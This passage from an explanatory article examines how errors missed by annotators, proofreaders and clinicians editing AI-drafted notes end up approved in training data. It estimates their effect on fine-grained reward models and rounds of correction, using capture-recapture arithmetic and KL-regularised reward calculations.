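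For training on corrections, the more serious danger is that a second reader may see a carefully marked page and assume that the unmarked text is fine. The study had no planted errors to test this directly, but the reviews of software marks are mildly reassuring. Translators starting from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the software did. Those who started from the software's marks ended with about 2.5 times as many as the software in English and 2.8 times as many in German, so the many errors it missed don't seem to have made them less thorough.

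### Estimating the errors that nobody marked

If two people mark errors in a text without seeing each other's marks, a developer can use the overlap to estimate how many errors both missed. This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones are in the next catch.

Say the readers find n₁ and n₂ errors, with m in common, and the unknown total is T. If the first reader's errors are no easier for the second reader than any others, then the share of them that the second reader also finds, m/n₁, estimates that reader's detection rate. The second reader's n₂ errors are therefore about m/n₁ of the total, which gives:

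T ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

*Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) credits the mathematician George Pólya with this solution to the proofreading problem. Statisticians had published the same estimate in 1949, according to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, and demographers use it to estimate the number of events such as births and deaths.

In an example from Plus Magazine, one reader finds 32 errors, another finds 23, and 16 errors are on both lists. The estimated total is 32 × 23 / 16 = 46. Together the readers find 39 different errors, so about seven remain. The first reader's detection rate is 16/23, or 70%, and the second's is 16/32, or 50%. If the readers find no errors in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

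#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that a reader who catches one error is no more likely than anyone else to have caught an easy one. Real errors differ in difficulty, and two readers tend to catch the same easy ones. Take the invented detection rates from earlier, 90% for misspellings and 30% for unsupported causal claims, and suppose that a set of summaries contains 50 of each:

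| Type | Real errors | Found by each reader | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 50 | 45 | 40.5 | 50 |
| Unsupported causal claims | 50 | 15 | 4.5 | 50 |
| Both types together | 100 | 60 | 45 | 80 |

The pooled estimate is 80 errors when there are 100, so it puts the detection rate at 75% instead of 60%. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that models with one fixed detection probability for every misprint can be extremely misleading for this reason. A developer can avoid much of the problem by estimating each type of error separately.

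Separate estimates don't help with errors that nobody in this pool of readers would notice. Adding 20 such errors would raise the real total to 120, but neither reader would find them, so n₁, n₂ and m would stay the same and the estimate would still be 80.

Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004) report in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a document. The estimate helps managers decide whether to inspect the document again. Most of the evaluations in their review favour a version of the method that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates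 are then substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found estimates that were too low and proposed correcting them with a factor based on past experience. Four separate readers per text would be expensive for most annotation projects, so a developer with two readers should treat the estimate as a minimum.

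Disagreement about which words to mark can also make the estimate too high. If two people notice the same mistranslation but mark different words, a strict comparison counts two errors with no overlap. The result depends on how developers decide whether two marks refer to the same error.

### What slower readers found

Translation research also provides real figures for such an estimate. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two groups annotate English–Russian translations from a 2024 machine translation contest, and compared the results with the contest's own annotations. A segment in this study is a paragraph.

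| Readers | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The in-house evaluators followed essentially the same protocol as the contest annotators but marked five times as many errors. They marked over seven times as many major errors, so the additional errors were not all trivial. Popov and colleagues suggest that the choice of annotators may matter more than the protocol. They could not afford to have the same people try every method, so the effects of skill, time and instructions can't be separated.

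The in-house evaluators found 52% of the errors that the professional translators marked. By the capture-recapture formula, the total is 3.34 / 0.52, or about 6.4 errors per segment. In the other direction, the professionals found 65% of the evaluators' errors, which gives 4.66 / 0.65, or about 7.2. The two estimates differ because the researchers measured the overlap separately in each direction instead of counting the shared errors once. They also counted the overlap as 100% when the group whose errors they were checking had marked nothing, which makes both totals somewhat too low.

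On these estimates, the professionals caught 65% to 73% of the errors, the in-house evaluators about half and the contest annotators about a tenth. The professionals' rate is similar to that of Google's translators, although the two were calculated differently. The contest annotators may have noticed some errors but thought them too small to mark, though that is unlikely to explain most of the major errors they left unmarked.

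The in-house evaluators also re-annotated the whole dataset twice, so that three of them had marked each segment. Two evaluators shared 59% of their errors on average. If each marked 3.34 errors per segment, the formula gives a total of only 5.7. The estimated total is thus lower when the second reader comes from the same pool than when the second reader is a professional translator. Persistent misses would produce this difference, but the professionals may also have applied stricter standards, especially to awkward phrasing.

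### Three proofreaders and a spellchecker

Newspapers are a good place to look for missed errors because journalists, editors and usually a spellchecker have already checked the text. For *Man or machine* (2024), Bick, Blom and colleagues took about 100,000 words from Danish newspapers of 1999 and the same amount from 2019. Three language professionals and a rule-based checker called DanProof each looked for spelling and grammar errors. The researchers then discussed every suspected error, settled disagreements with the official dictionary, and confirmed 520 errors in the older texts and 230 in the newer ones.

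| Reader | Share found, 1999 | Found by nobody else, 1999 | Share found, 2019 | Found by nobody else, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreader A | 46.4% | 3.5% | 41.2% | 5.6% |
| Proofreader B | 48.0% | 8.8% | 35.6% | 10.3% |
| Proofreader C | 57.1% | 3.1% | 43.8% | 5.2% |
| DanProof | 73.3% | 16.4% | 71.7% | 23.6% |

Every reader found errors that the other three had missed. Proofreader B found the fewest errors in the 2019 texts but more unique ones than either colleague. A second reader with a low detection rate can therefore still be useful.

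The proofreaders tended to mark the same errors. All three marked the same 18% of the known errors in the 1999 texts and the same 15% in the 2019 texts. If they had marked errors independently, these figures would have been about 13% and 6%. Some errors were easy for everyone and others were probably hard for everyone, a pattern that makes capture-recapture estimates too low.

All three proofreaders caught a smaller share of the errors in 2019, when errors were less than half as common. They may have been less alert because errors were rarer. But better spellcheckers had also removed many easy errors before publication, so more of the remaining errors were ones in which each word is correct by itself.

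DanProof found the most errors that no one else caught, because it compares every word with a dictionary and a set of grammatical rules, where a person might skim. But 36% of its marks on the 2019 texts were false alarms, compared with at most 9% for any proofreader.

Treating the three proofreaders as one reader and DanProof as the other gives another estimate. In the 1999 texts, the proofreaders together found 83.6% of the known errors, DanProof found 73.3%, and both found 56.9%. The formula gives a total of about 560, so all four readers missed about 40 errors. For the 2019 texts, it gives about 262, which is 32 more than the known errors. A person and a rule-based program are closer to independent than two people are, so this estimate should be better than one from two proofreaders. It still leaves out any error that neither kind of reader can detect.

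### Models as second readers

A language model can also reread annotated text, much more cheaply than a professional can. CriticGPT's audit of "flawless" answers showed that a model could point out problems that a second annotator working alone seldom reported. A model's usefulness depends on how many errors it finds and whether people miss those errors.

The Google study used two systems to mark errors, one that prompted GPT-4 and one built on Gemini 1.0 Pro. Both are now old, and they marked far fewer errors than the translators did. Even so, translators who began with the systems' marks agreed better with the human-reviewed annotations than translators who began without them, in all but one comparison, which was a tie. Those who began with the marks also took 12% less time for translations into English and 2% less for translations into German. Popov and colleagues found that a system based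 on GPT-4o covered 44% of the professionals' errors, compared with 52% for the in-house evaluators and 21% for the hurried contest annotators.

#### Errors in scientific papers

In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), two models planted errors designed to undermine main claims in machine learning papers, one claim per error. Five models then read 713 altered papers and listed up to ten suspect passages in each, the most serious first. The best model, GPT-5, listed the planted error for 39.1% of the papers and ranked it first for 9.0%.

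These figures are low partly because of the study's design. After planting an error, each model searched for it in a fresh session, and the researchers discarded the error if the model found it. Only 7% of GPT-5's original errors passed this and the earlier filters. The results are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often a model would find an ordinary mistake.

Newer models have done better on errors that were not filtered this way. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 real errors in the equations and proofs of 26 retracted papers. Someone had eventually noticed each of these errors, so the test does not include errors that people keep missing.

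In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers and tested twelve reviewing systems. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, which combines several models and reads the cited papers, had the best result on astrophysics, at 70.6%. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had the best result on machine learning, at 81.1%.

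When the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro in one sentence to write a referee report, it found 11.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 11.1% in machine learning. With detailed instructions on what to check, it found 37.3% and 51.1%. If a developer only asks a model to review some text, the model may therefore report few of the errors it could find.

Detection also varied by type of error. In the astrophysics papers, the best system found 91.1% of the numerical errors, but no system found more than 46.7% of the citation errors, in which the paper misstates what another paper says. Only Skepthical, which has to open the cited papers, found more than 26.7%. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could have downloaded them but never did. The causal claim in the tram summary is a similar error, because a reader has to check it against the council's report. A model that sees only the summary has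 no better chance of catching it than a person who sees only the summary.

#### Do two models miss the same errors?

A second model helps most if its misses are unrelated to the first's. Zubeldia and colleagues measured how closely the systems' detections in astrophysics matched, using a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical results. Pairs of systems scored between 0.2 and 0.54. Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions scored 0.27 overall, but only about 0.04 on numerical errors and on citation errors.

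If the two systems miss numerical and citation errors independently of each other, the chance that both overlook a numerical error is about 2% (0.20 × 0.09), and the chance that both overlook a citation error is about 39% (0.53 × 0.73). Using both systems would then catch nearly all the numerical errors but leave many misquoted sources in approved text. The study had no human reviewers, so it cannot show how often models and people overlook the same errors.

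In most categories, fewer than 10% of most systems' complaints about clean copies of the papers were clearly wrong. Mathematics was the exception, where 30% of the leading systems' complaints about astrophysics papers and 67% of those about machine learning papers were false. A developer who accepted these complaints without checking them would label correct equations "has error".

A model can also recognise that a text contains an error but locate it in the wrong place. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores detecting an error separately from locating it. One of its tests uses arguments that are right about whether a program works but wrong about what the fault is. If span labels contain this kind of mistake, training penalises a correct passage and leaves the real error approved.

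### Telling a model how many errors to find

The number of errors a model reports can depend on a number in the prompt. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven known errors. In some prompts, Yang only asked whether the text had errors. In others, Yang stated an exact number, which was correct, two too high or two too low.

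When the number stated in the prompt rose by four, from its lowest value to its highest, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.28 to 3.74 more errors on average. The two Gemini models reported only 0.14 and 0.21 more, but they were not more accurate, because they reported too few errors whatever the prompt said.

In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported only one, "theirselves" for "themselves", when the prompt didn't say how many there were. When the prompt said there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more, four of them nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. Low numbers make models report fewer errors. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 when given no number and two when the prompt said there were two.

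Even telling the models the correct number of errors did little to help them find the right ones. In a second test, the models had to rewrite 83 of the passages in full, so that Yang could compare their corrections with those of human annotators. Stating the true number raised the score for reporting the right number of errors by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score for making the right corrections by only 0.04.

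Yang recommends leaving expected numbers out of the prompt and checking where the reported errors are as well as how many there are. This is especially important in capture-recapture. If a developer tells a model that the first annotator found four errors, the model may report about four whatever the text contains. In that case, n₂ would not measure what a second reader found.

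## What users leave unedited in deployed systems

Many products collect corrections from people who are doing their ordinary jobs and have not been asked to look for errors. An AI scribe, for example, listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. The vendor can then compare the draft with the signed note and train on the differences, as Yao and colleagues did with SALT. Errors the doctor missed are in both versions, so the comparison does not show them.

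### How much physicians change

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe over two months in 2024. For technical reasons, the vendor could supply edit data for only 960 notes. In the median note, the physician changed 9.0% of the words, but the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

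The vendor's measure divides the number of added, replaced and deleted words by the length of the final note. A physician who keeps every word of a 200-word draft and adds 50 therefore scores 20%. Such additions seem to be common. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors who used a scribe for 248 notes added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero, so they kept the whole draft in at least half the notes.

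The Davis physicians also rated 356 of their drafts for errors and found nothing of concern in 68%. Omissions were the most common fault, in 18% of drafts, followed by invented information, in 11.5%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician thought an error could have caused serious harm if left in. One such error was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not part of the plan.

If the 960 notes resembled the 356, physicians edited 85% of notes but saw a fault in only 32%. They would then have edited more than half of all notes for some other reason, so an edit is weak evidence of an error. We can't tell from the ratings how many unedited notes contained errors, because the physicians rated notes from their own visits and could have missed the same error again.

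### What they change, and why

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues compared 314 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that 73 clinicians signed at the University of California, Irvine. They identified 713 changed passages, some of which fell into several categories. Tests, procedures and orders were changed in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes to terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) were less common. One edit changed a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg.

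These figures count edits, and errors may follow a different pattern. Clinicians might change orders more often than diagnoses because the drafts contain more wrong orders, or because a wrong order is easier to notice. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, and the researchers did not check whether the signed versions were correct.

The reasons for an edit are also hard to infer from the text. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the same group interviewed 30 clinicians. Some edits corrected plain errors, such as the scribe attributing a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. Others added details that insurers demand before they will pay for an operation, or shortened text that the clinician found too wordy. Clinicians also made diagnoses less definite, partly to protect themselves legally. One had learned to write "low suspicion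 for lupus" because a flat denial might turn out to be wrong.

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) likewise reports that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added cautious wording more often than they removed it. Some users do tone down statements that go beyond the evidence, which is mildly encouraging for errors like the causal claim in the tram summary. But changes of certainty appeared in only 4.1% of the passages at Irvine, and nobody counted the overconfident statements that clinicians left in.

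### Why the spread between physicians matters

A physician who leaves a scribe's text unedited may have checked it carefully, rushed through it or merely tolerated the wording, and an annotator's lack of edits is just as ambiguous. Heavy editing is ambiguous too, since some physicians rewrite accurate text in their own style. Any mixture of these habits could produce the range from 1.9% to 69.3% at Davis.

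It could also come from differences in the drafts, because a generic draft suits some specialties better than others. The median share of words changed was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology, though the otolaryngology figure comes from only 21 notes. Clinicians can also improve their own drafts by speaking differently. Several at Irvine had learned to describe aloud what a patient was pointing at so that the scribe would capture it. These clinicians may edit less than their colleagues and be just as careful.

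When a developer pools the data, the physicians who edit least supply most of the approved text. In an invented example, two physicians receive drafts averaging 300 words. One signs 800 notes and changes 2% of the words, and the other signs 100 notes and changes 60%. The first supplies 95% of the unchanged words, and the second 79% of the changed ones. A model trained on both would learn what to keep mainly from the first physician and what to change mainly from the second. If the first misses errors through haste and the second edits to suit personal taste, the model would learn both the scribe's errors and that taste. The difference in workload is realistic, since the number of notes per physician at Davis ranged from 10 to 809. Separating the notes by physician would show the developer who edits more, but not whether the one who edits less reads the drafts closely.

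#### Differences of taste

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth study by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, gives some idea of how much clinicians differ in taste and judgement. According to the paper, the conversations it analyses consist of patients' messages from 2020 to 2024 and the replies that clinicians wrote. Nearly all of these conversations served as training data. The university's news release of July 2026, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, instead suggests that physicians had edited AI drafts, because it says the 146,000 conversations came from a patient portal "that uses AI to draft responses".

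For the tests, models drafted replies to 700 messages, some of them partly synthetic. Another model then compared each draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, to estimate how much the clinician would have had to add and delete to arrive at their own wording. The study therefore does not record what clinicians would actually have left unedited.

By this estimate, the best drafts would have saved clinicians about a quarter of the editing. When three experts answered the same 40 messages, using one expert's reply as a draft for another would have saved a similar amount, 24%. The experts agreed least on treatment plans and on backup plans in case the patient's symptoms changed. Some clinicians thought backup plans burdened patients more than they helped.

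Physicians given a draft seem to change much less than this. Clinical notes and messages are different tasks, but the median edit at Davis was only 9.0%, and many physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues sent even faulty messages unedited. People probably accept much text they would not have written themselves. A developer who treats an unedited sentence as the user's preferred wording therefore assumes too much, even when the sentence is true.

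#### Drafts that nobody uses

The records also leave out drafts that users discard. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers in New York used 19.4% of the replies a model drafted for them. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. At Irvine, some clinicians used the scribe only for the sections of a note they considered reliable. If a developer trains only on drafts that people edited or sent, the data will underrepresent the drafts they liked least, and approval will look more common than it was.

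### Errors in signed notes

To find out what users missed, someone has to compare the signed text with its source. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This widely repeated figure seems to come from such a comparison and to show that human review works very well.

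The original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), examined a different technology. It used 217 notes that physicians had dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The percentages are the shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error, and they reflect the combined work of the transcriptionist and the physician.

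| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's transcript | 63.6% | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 7.8% | 21 | 328 |

The transcriptionists, whose job was to find errors, removed 91% of the clinically significant ones. The physicians then removed about half of the clinically significant errors that remained, and 29% of all remaining errors. Errors that a professional has missed are presumably harder to spot, so physicians might have removed a larger share of the errors in a raw transcript. But an AI scribe's draft usually goes straight to the physician, so the fall to 7.8% doesn't show how well one busy reader would do alone.

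The physicians corrected some types of error more often than others, although the numbers are small. Medication errors fell from 15 to 6 between the transcriptionist's version and the signed one. Errors in diagnoses fell only from 21 to 18, and all 15 errors in the results of physical examinations remained. Where a recording was unintelligible, the transcriptionist left a row of question marks for the physician to fill in. 16 signed notes still contained them, so some physicians probably did not read their notes before signing. Training that treats unedited text as correct would treat the question marks as correct too.

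Zhou and colleagues could count these errors because they had the recordings, which an assistant replayed at different speeds to make a reference transcript. Even then, each of their two annotators missed about a fifth of the errors that the other found. Developers of AI scribes could audit a sample of signed notes in the same way to estimate what share of errors each physician catches, but they may no longer have the recordings. O'Kane and colleagues note that products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but a company that deletes the audio and keeps the edits can no longer find out what the physicians missed.

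Without such an audit, a drop in editing can be mistaken for an improvement in the drafts. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot with 100 hospital admissions in which junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones. Senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring how many notes physicians leave unedited, since a change could be an early sign that they are checking less carefully. A rise could equally mean that the drafts have improved, so a hospital would still need to check some of the notes against what happened in the visit.

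### Training on the edits

Edits can be harmful training data even when the clinician is right. A doctor may add a test result that arrived after the scribe wrote its draft. If a developer trains a model to produce the edited note from the original inputs, the model learns to supply test results that aren't in its inputs. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 visits recorded by a commercial scribe and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support.

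The researchers tested the effect on summaries of hospital stays. Because real edits are confidential, they had GPT-5.5 simulate edits using summaries that clinicians had written for the same patients. They then fine-tuned three small models on the edited drafts. For one, Qwen-2.5-7B, a score for matching the clinicians' medical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, but a rating of accuracy against the patient's records fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. When the researchers reversed the unsupported edits before fine-tuning, the models largely kept their accuracy and still matched the clinicians' summaries better than they had originally.

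This filter applies only to text that the clinician changed, so errors in unedited text still go into training. It can also restore an error that the clinician removed. If a clinician deletes a statement that the records support but the patient has since corrected by phone, the filter treats the deletion as unsupported and puts the statement back. The experiment does not measure the harm from missed errors, because the simulated editor was instructed to make each draft match the clinical content of the clinician's summary, and so would overlook fewer errors than a real clinician.

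Evidence from real users is scarcer outside medicine. Jeong and colleagues point out that an earlier study of edits to news summaries and emails also relied entirely on simulated users. The same ambiguity would affect a code assistant trained on the suggestions that programmers accept. If it proposed `[[]] * n`, the faulty line from OpenAI's study of code review, and a programmer accepted it with one keystroke, training that rewards accepted suggestions would reward the bug. Waiting a month to see whether the line survives would help if the programmer found the fault in that time, but the line could also survive because nobody had yet run the program in a way that exposes the fault.

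## How much missed errors distort the reward: a calculation

A developer who knows how often annotators catch each type of error can estimate how much the missed errors weaken the training signal. Fine-Grained RLHF is a convenient example because it scores every span, giving +1 if no error is marked and −1 if one is.

Let d_k be the detection rate for errors of type k, such as misspellings or unsupported causal claims, and let f be the false-flag rate. We assume that each span contains at most one error and that annotators flag all correct spans at the same rate.

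### The average label of an error

Annotators mark an error of type k with probability d_k, which gives it −1, and otherwise leave it with +1. Its average label is:

d_k × (−1) + (1 − d_k) × (+1) = 1 − 2d_k

By the same reasoning, correct text gets an average label of 1 − 2f. The penalty for making the error is the difference between the two:

(1 − 2f) − (1 − 2d_k) = 2(d_k − f)

The penalty would be 2 with perfect annotators (d_k = 1, f = 0), but real annotators reduce it to 2(d_k − f).

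If annotators catch 30% of unsupported causal claims (an invented rate), the average label for these claims is +0.4, which looks like approval. If annotators also never flag correct text, the correct alternative gets +1, so training still favours it. But the penalty for the unsupported claim is 0.6, instead of the 2 it would be if annotators caught every one. Training favours the error only if f, the rate at which annotators flag correct text, is higher than d_k, the rate at which they catch that type of error.

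*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same quantity for models that learn from automatic checks, such as tests that run a program. It uses Youden's index, J, which is the share of good answers that a checker accepts minus the share of bad answers that it accepts. Annotators accept 1 − f of the correct spans and 1 − d_k of the errors by leaving them unmarked, so J = (1 − f) − (1 − d_k) = d_k − f. In the paper's mathematical model, bad answers die out if J is positive, stay as common as they were if J is zero, and take over if J is negative.

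For a persistent miss, d_k is 0 and J is −f. Training then does not discourage the error, and it slightly favours the error if annotators sometimes flag the correct version.

### When the reward model answers yes or no

The language model learns from the reward model's output, which can be better or worse than the annotators' labels.

Suppose the reward model can recognise unsupported causal claims, and annotators marked 30% of those in its training data. If it outputs a probability, it will learn to give each such claim a 30% chance of being marked. The developer can turn that into a reward of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = +0.4, the same as the average label. Wu and colleagues used a yes-or-no verdict instead. Since a mark is less likely than not, the best guess for every such claim is "no error", so the reward model passes all of them, even though annotators missed only 70%.

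| Detection rate | Share the annotators miss | Average reward | Yes-or-no reward | Share the yes-or-no model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | −0.8 | −1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | −0.2 | −1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | +0.4 | +1 | 100% |

A yes-or-no verdict therefore repairs the labels for errors that annotators catch more than half the time, and ruins them for the rest.

A reward model can seldom identify an error with certainty. Suppose that a share q of the sentences it cannot tell apart are wrong. If we ignore false flags, annotators have marked a share q × d_k of these sentences, and the reward model outputs "has error" only if this share is above 0.5. With a detection rate d_k of 0.9, q has to exceed 56%. With a rate of 0.6, it has to exceed 83%, so even when annotators catch most errors of a type, their misses lead the reward model to accept some sentences that are more likely wrong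 than right. With a rate below 0.5, the reward model never outputs "has error", however high q is.

If the reward model can't distinguish wrong sentences from correct ones at all, it gives both the same reward, and the penalty disappears however careful the annotators were. This would happen if the reward model scored the tram summary without the council's report. The penalties calculated from d_k and f are therefore close to the best a developer can expect from averaged rewards.

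### From rewards to probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the penalty for drifting from the starting model usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new model writes. Training then tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL divergence

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form, in which exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x:

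new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the maximum, a small change to the probability of any answer must leave the objective unchanged, apart from a term λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. This gives, for every answer:

reward − β × (log(new / old) + 1) + λ = 0

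Solving for the new probability gives the exponential form, since λ and the 1 are the same for all answers and only affect the overall scale. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

To compare an error with the correct version, divide one probability by the other. The result is the odds of the error, and the overall scale cancels out:

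new odds = old odds × exp(−2(d_k − f) / β)

The calculation assumes that spans don't affect each other's rewards and that training reaches the optimum, which real training runs may not do.

#### Three errors

This example uses a model that writes a correct span 90% of the time and makes each of three errors 3.33% of the time. Annotators catch the easy error 90% of the time, the medium one 60% and the hard one 30%, and they never flag correct text. With β = 1, averaged rewards multiply the odds of the three errors by exp(−1.8) = 0.17, exp(−1.2) = 0.30 and exp(−0.6) = 0.55. Yes-or-no rewards multiply the odds of the first two by exp(−2) = 0.14 and leave the third unchanged. The table gives the resulting errors per 1,000 spans, rounded.

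| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All errors | Hard errors as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 | 33% |
| After training with perfect labels | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 14.8 | 33% |
| After training with averaged rewards | 5.9 | 10.8 | 19.6 | 36.2 | 54% |
| After training with yes-or-no rewards | 4.8 | 4.8 | 35.4 | 44.9 | 79% |

Training helps in every case, but much less than it would with perfect labels. Under yes-or-no rewards, the hard error becomes slightly more common than before training, because the easier errors lose probability and the hard error and correct text both gain it, with the odds between them unchanged.

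If the same annotators then evaluated the two models trained on their labels, they would report a 70% drop in errors for both. The real drops are 55% for the model trained with yes-or-no rewards and 64% for the other. The annotators could not tell that the first model makes about a quarter more errors than the second.

#### Is β = 1 realistic?

Wu and colleagues set β to 0.3 and used rewards of ±0.3 for relevance and ±0.5 for factual accuracy. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so their settings are equivalent to rewards of ±1 with β = 1.0 for relevance and 0.6 for factual accuracy. At 0.6, training changes the model more, and the hard error's share of all errors rises further, to 67% with averaged rewards and 93% with the yes-or-no rewards they used. Nobody has measured their workers' detection rates, so these percentages are not estimates for their model.

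A smaller β leaves fewer errors, but annotators miss a larger share of them. Training for longer can have the same effect. Rad and colleagues consider a training step that multiplies each probability by an exponential of the reward and limits drift only from the previous step. Over many such steps the exponents add up, which has the same effect as a smaller β. Every error with a positive J eventually disappears, and the hard ones disappear last. For these errors, Rad and colleagues predict that noisy rewards change how fast the model learns but not the final result. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

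The prediction changes if the penalty ties the model to its starting point throughout training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, points out that training then settles at a mixture of good and bad answers that depends on J, so more training won't necessarily close the gap. This is consistent with the formula for the odds, under which the hard error keeps 55% of its original odds at β = 1 with averaged rewards, however long training continues.

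### Rounds of correcting and copying

Fine-tuning on corrected text involves no rewards, so it needs a separate estimate. Developers can repeat the fine-tuning in rounds, with people correcting drafts written by each new model. Suppose each new model repeats the errors that survived the last round of correction, at the same rate, and adds none of its own.

If annotators catch 60% of errors in each round and miss the rest purely by chance, 40% remain after the first round, 16% after the second and 6.4% after the third, so repeated rounds make up for mediocre annotators.

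Further rounds of correction can't make up for persistent misses. Suppose that annotators always miss 30% of the errors and catch 86% of the others in each round. The detection rate in the first round is again about 60% (0.7 × 0.86 ≈ 0.6), but about 30% of the errors survive every later round. The three equally common types from the last example, with detection rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, also average 60%. After the first round, their surviving share falls between that of this case and that of a case where every error is equally likely to be caught.

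| Why annotators miss errors | Left after round 1 | Left after round 2 | Left after round 3 | Corrections in round 2, per 100 original errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 24 |
| Three types of different difficulty | 40% | 22% | 13.6% | 18 |
| 30% persistent misses | 40% | 31.4% | 30.2% | 9 |

After one round, the developer can't use the number of corrections to tell these cases apart. After two, the number is misleading because it falls fastest in the case where the most errors remain. A developer in that case would have the most reason to believe that the model was nearly fixed. In the case with three types, the hard one makes up 84% of the errors left after the third round.

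Real models also introduce new errors as they change, and they don't copy the old ones exactly. Neither of these helps annotators notice the errors they keep missing.

### Most unmarked text is still correct

All these figures describe what happens to errors, but most text has no errors. If 100 of 1,000 spans contain an error and annotators catch 60 of them without any false flags, they leave 940 spans unmarked, of which 40 are wrong. The label "no error" is therefore right for about 96% of the unmarked spans, and a model that learns from them learns mostly from good examples. This is probably one reason the methods that reward unmarked text have still improved their models.

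High accuracy of this kind is easy to achieve, though, because 90% of the spans would have the right label even if the annotators had marked nothing. An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show where the wrong labels are. If the 100 errors are divided equally among the easy, medium and hard types, the 40 misses consist of about 3 easy errors, 13 medium ones and 23 hard ones. About 70% of the hard errors then have the wrong label, even though 96% of all labels are right.

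Explicit labels have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the dataset of labelled reasoning steps, are wrong. A developer would need to know whether the wrong labels are scattered at random or concentrated on one kind of faulty step. In controlled training experiments, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that the outcome depended on the pattern of errors in the reward, not on the overall error rate.

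### How silence can reward length

So far, the calculation has compared an error with a correct version of the same span. When a model decides whether to add another sentence, the alternative is to stop, which gets zero reward. Adding the sentence therefore increases the expected reward only if the average label is positive.

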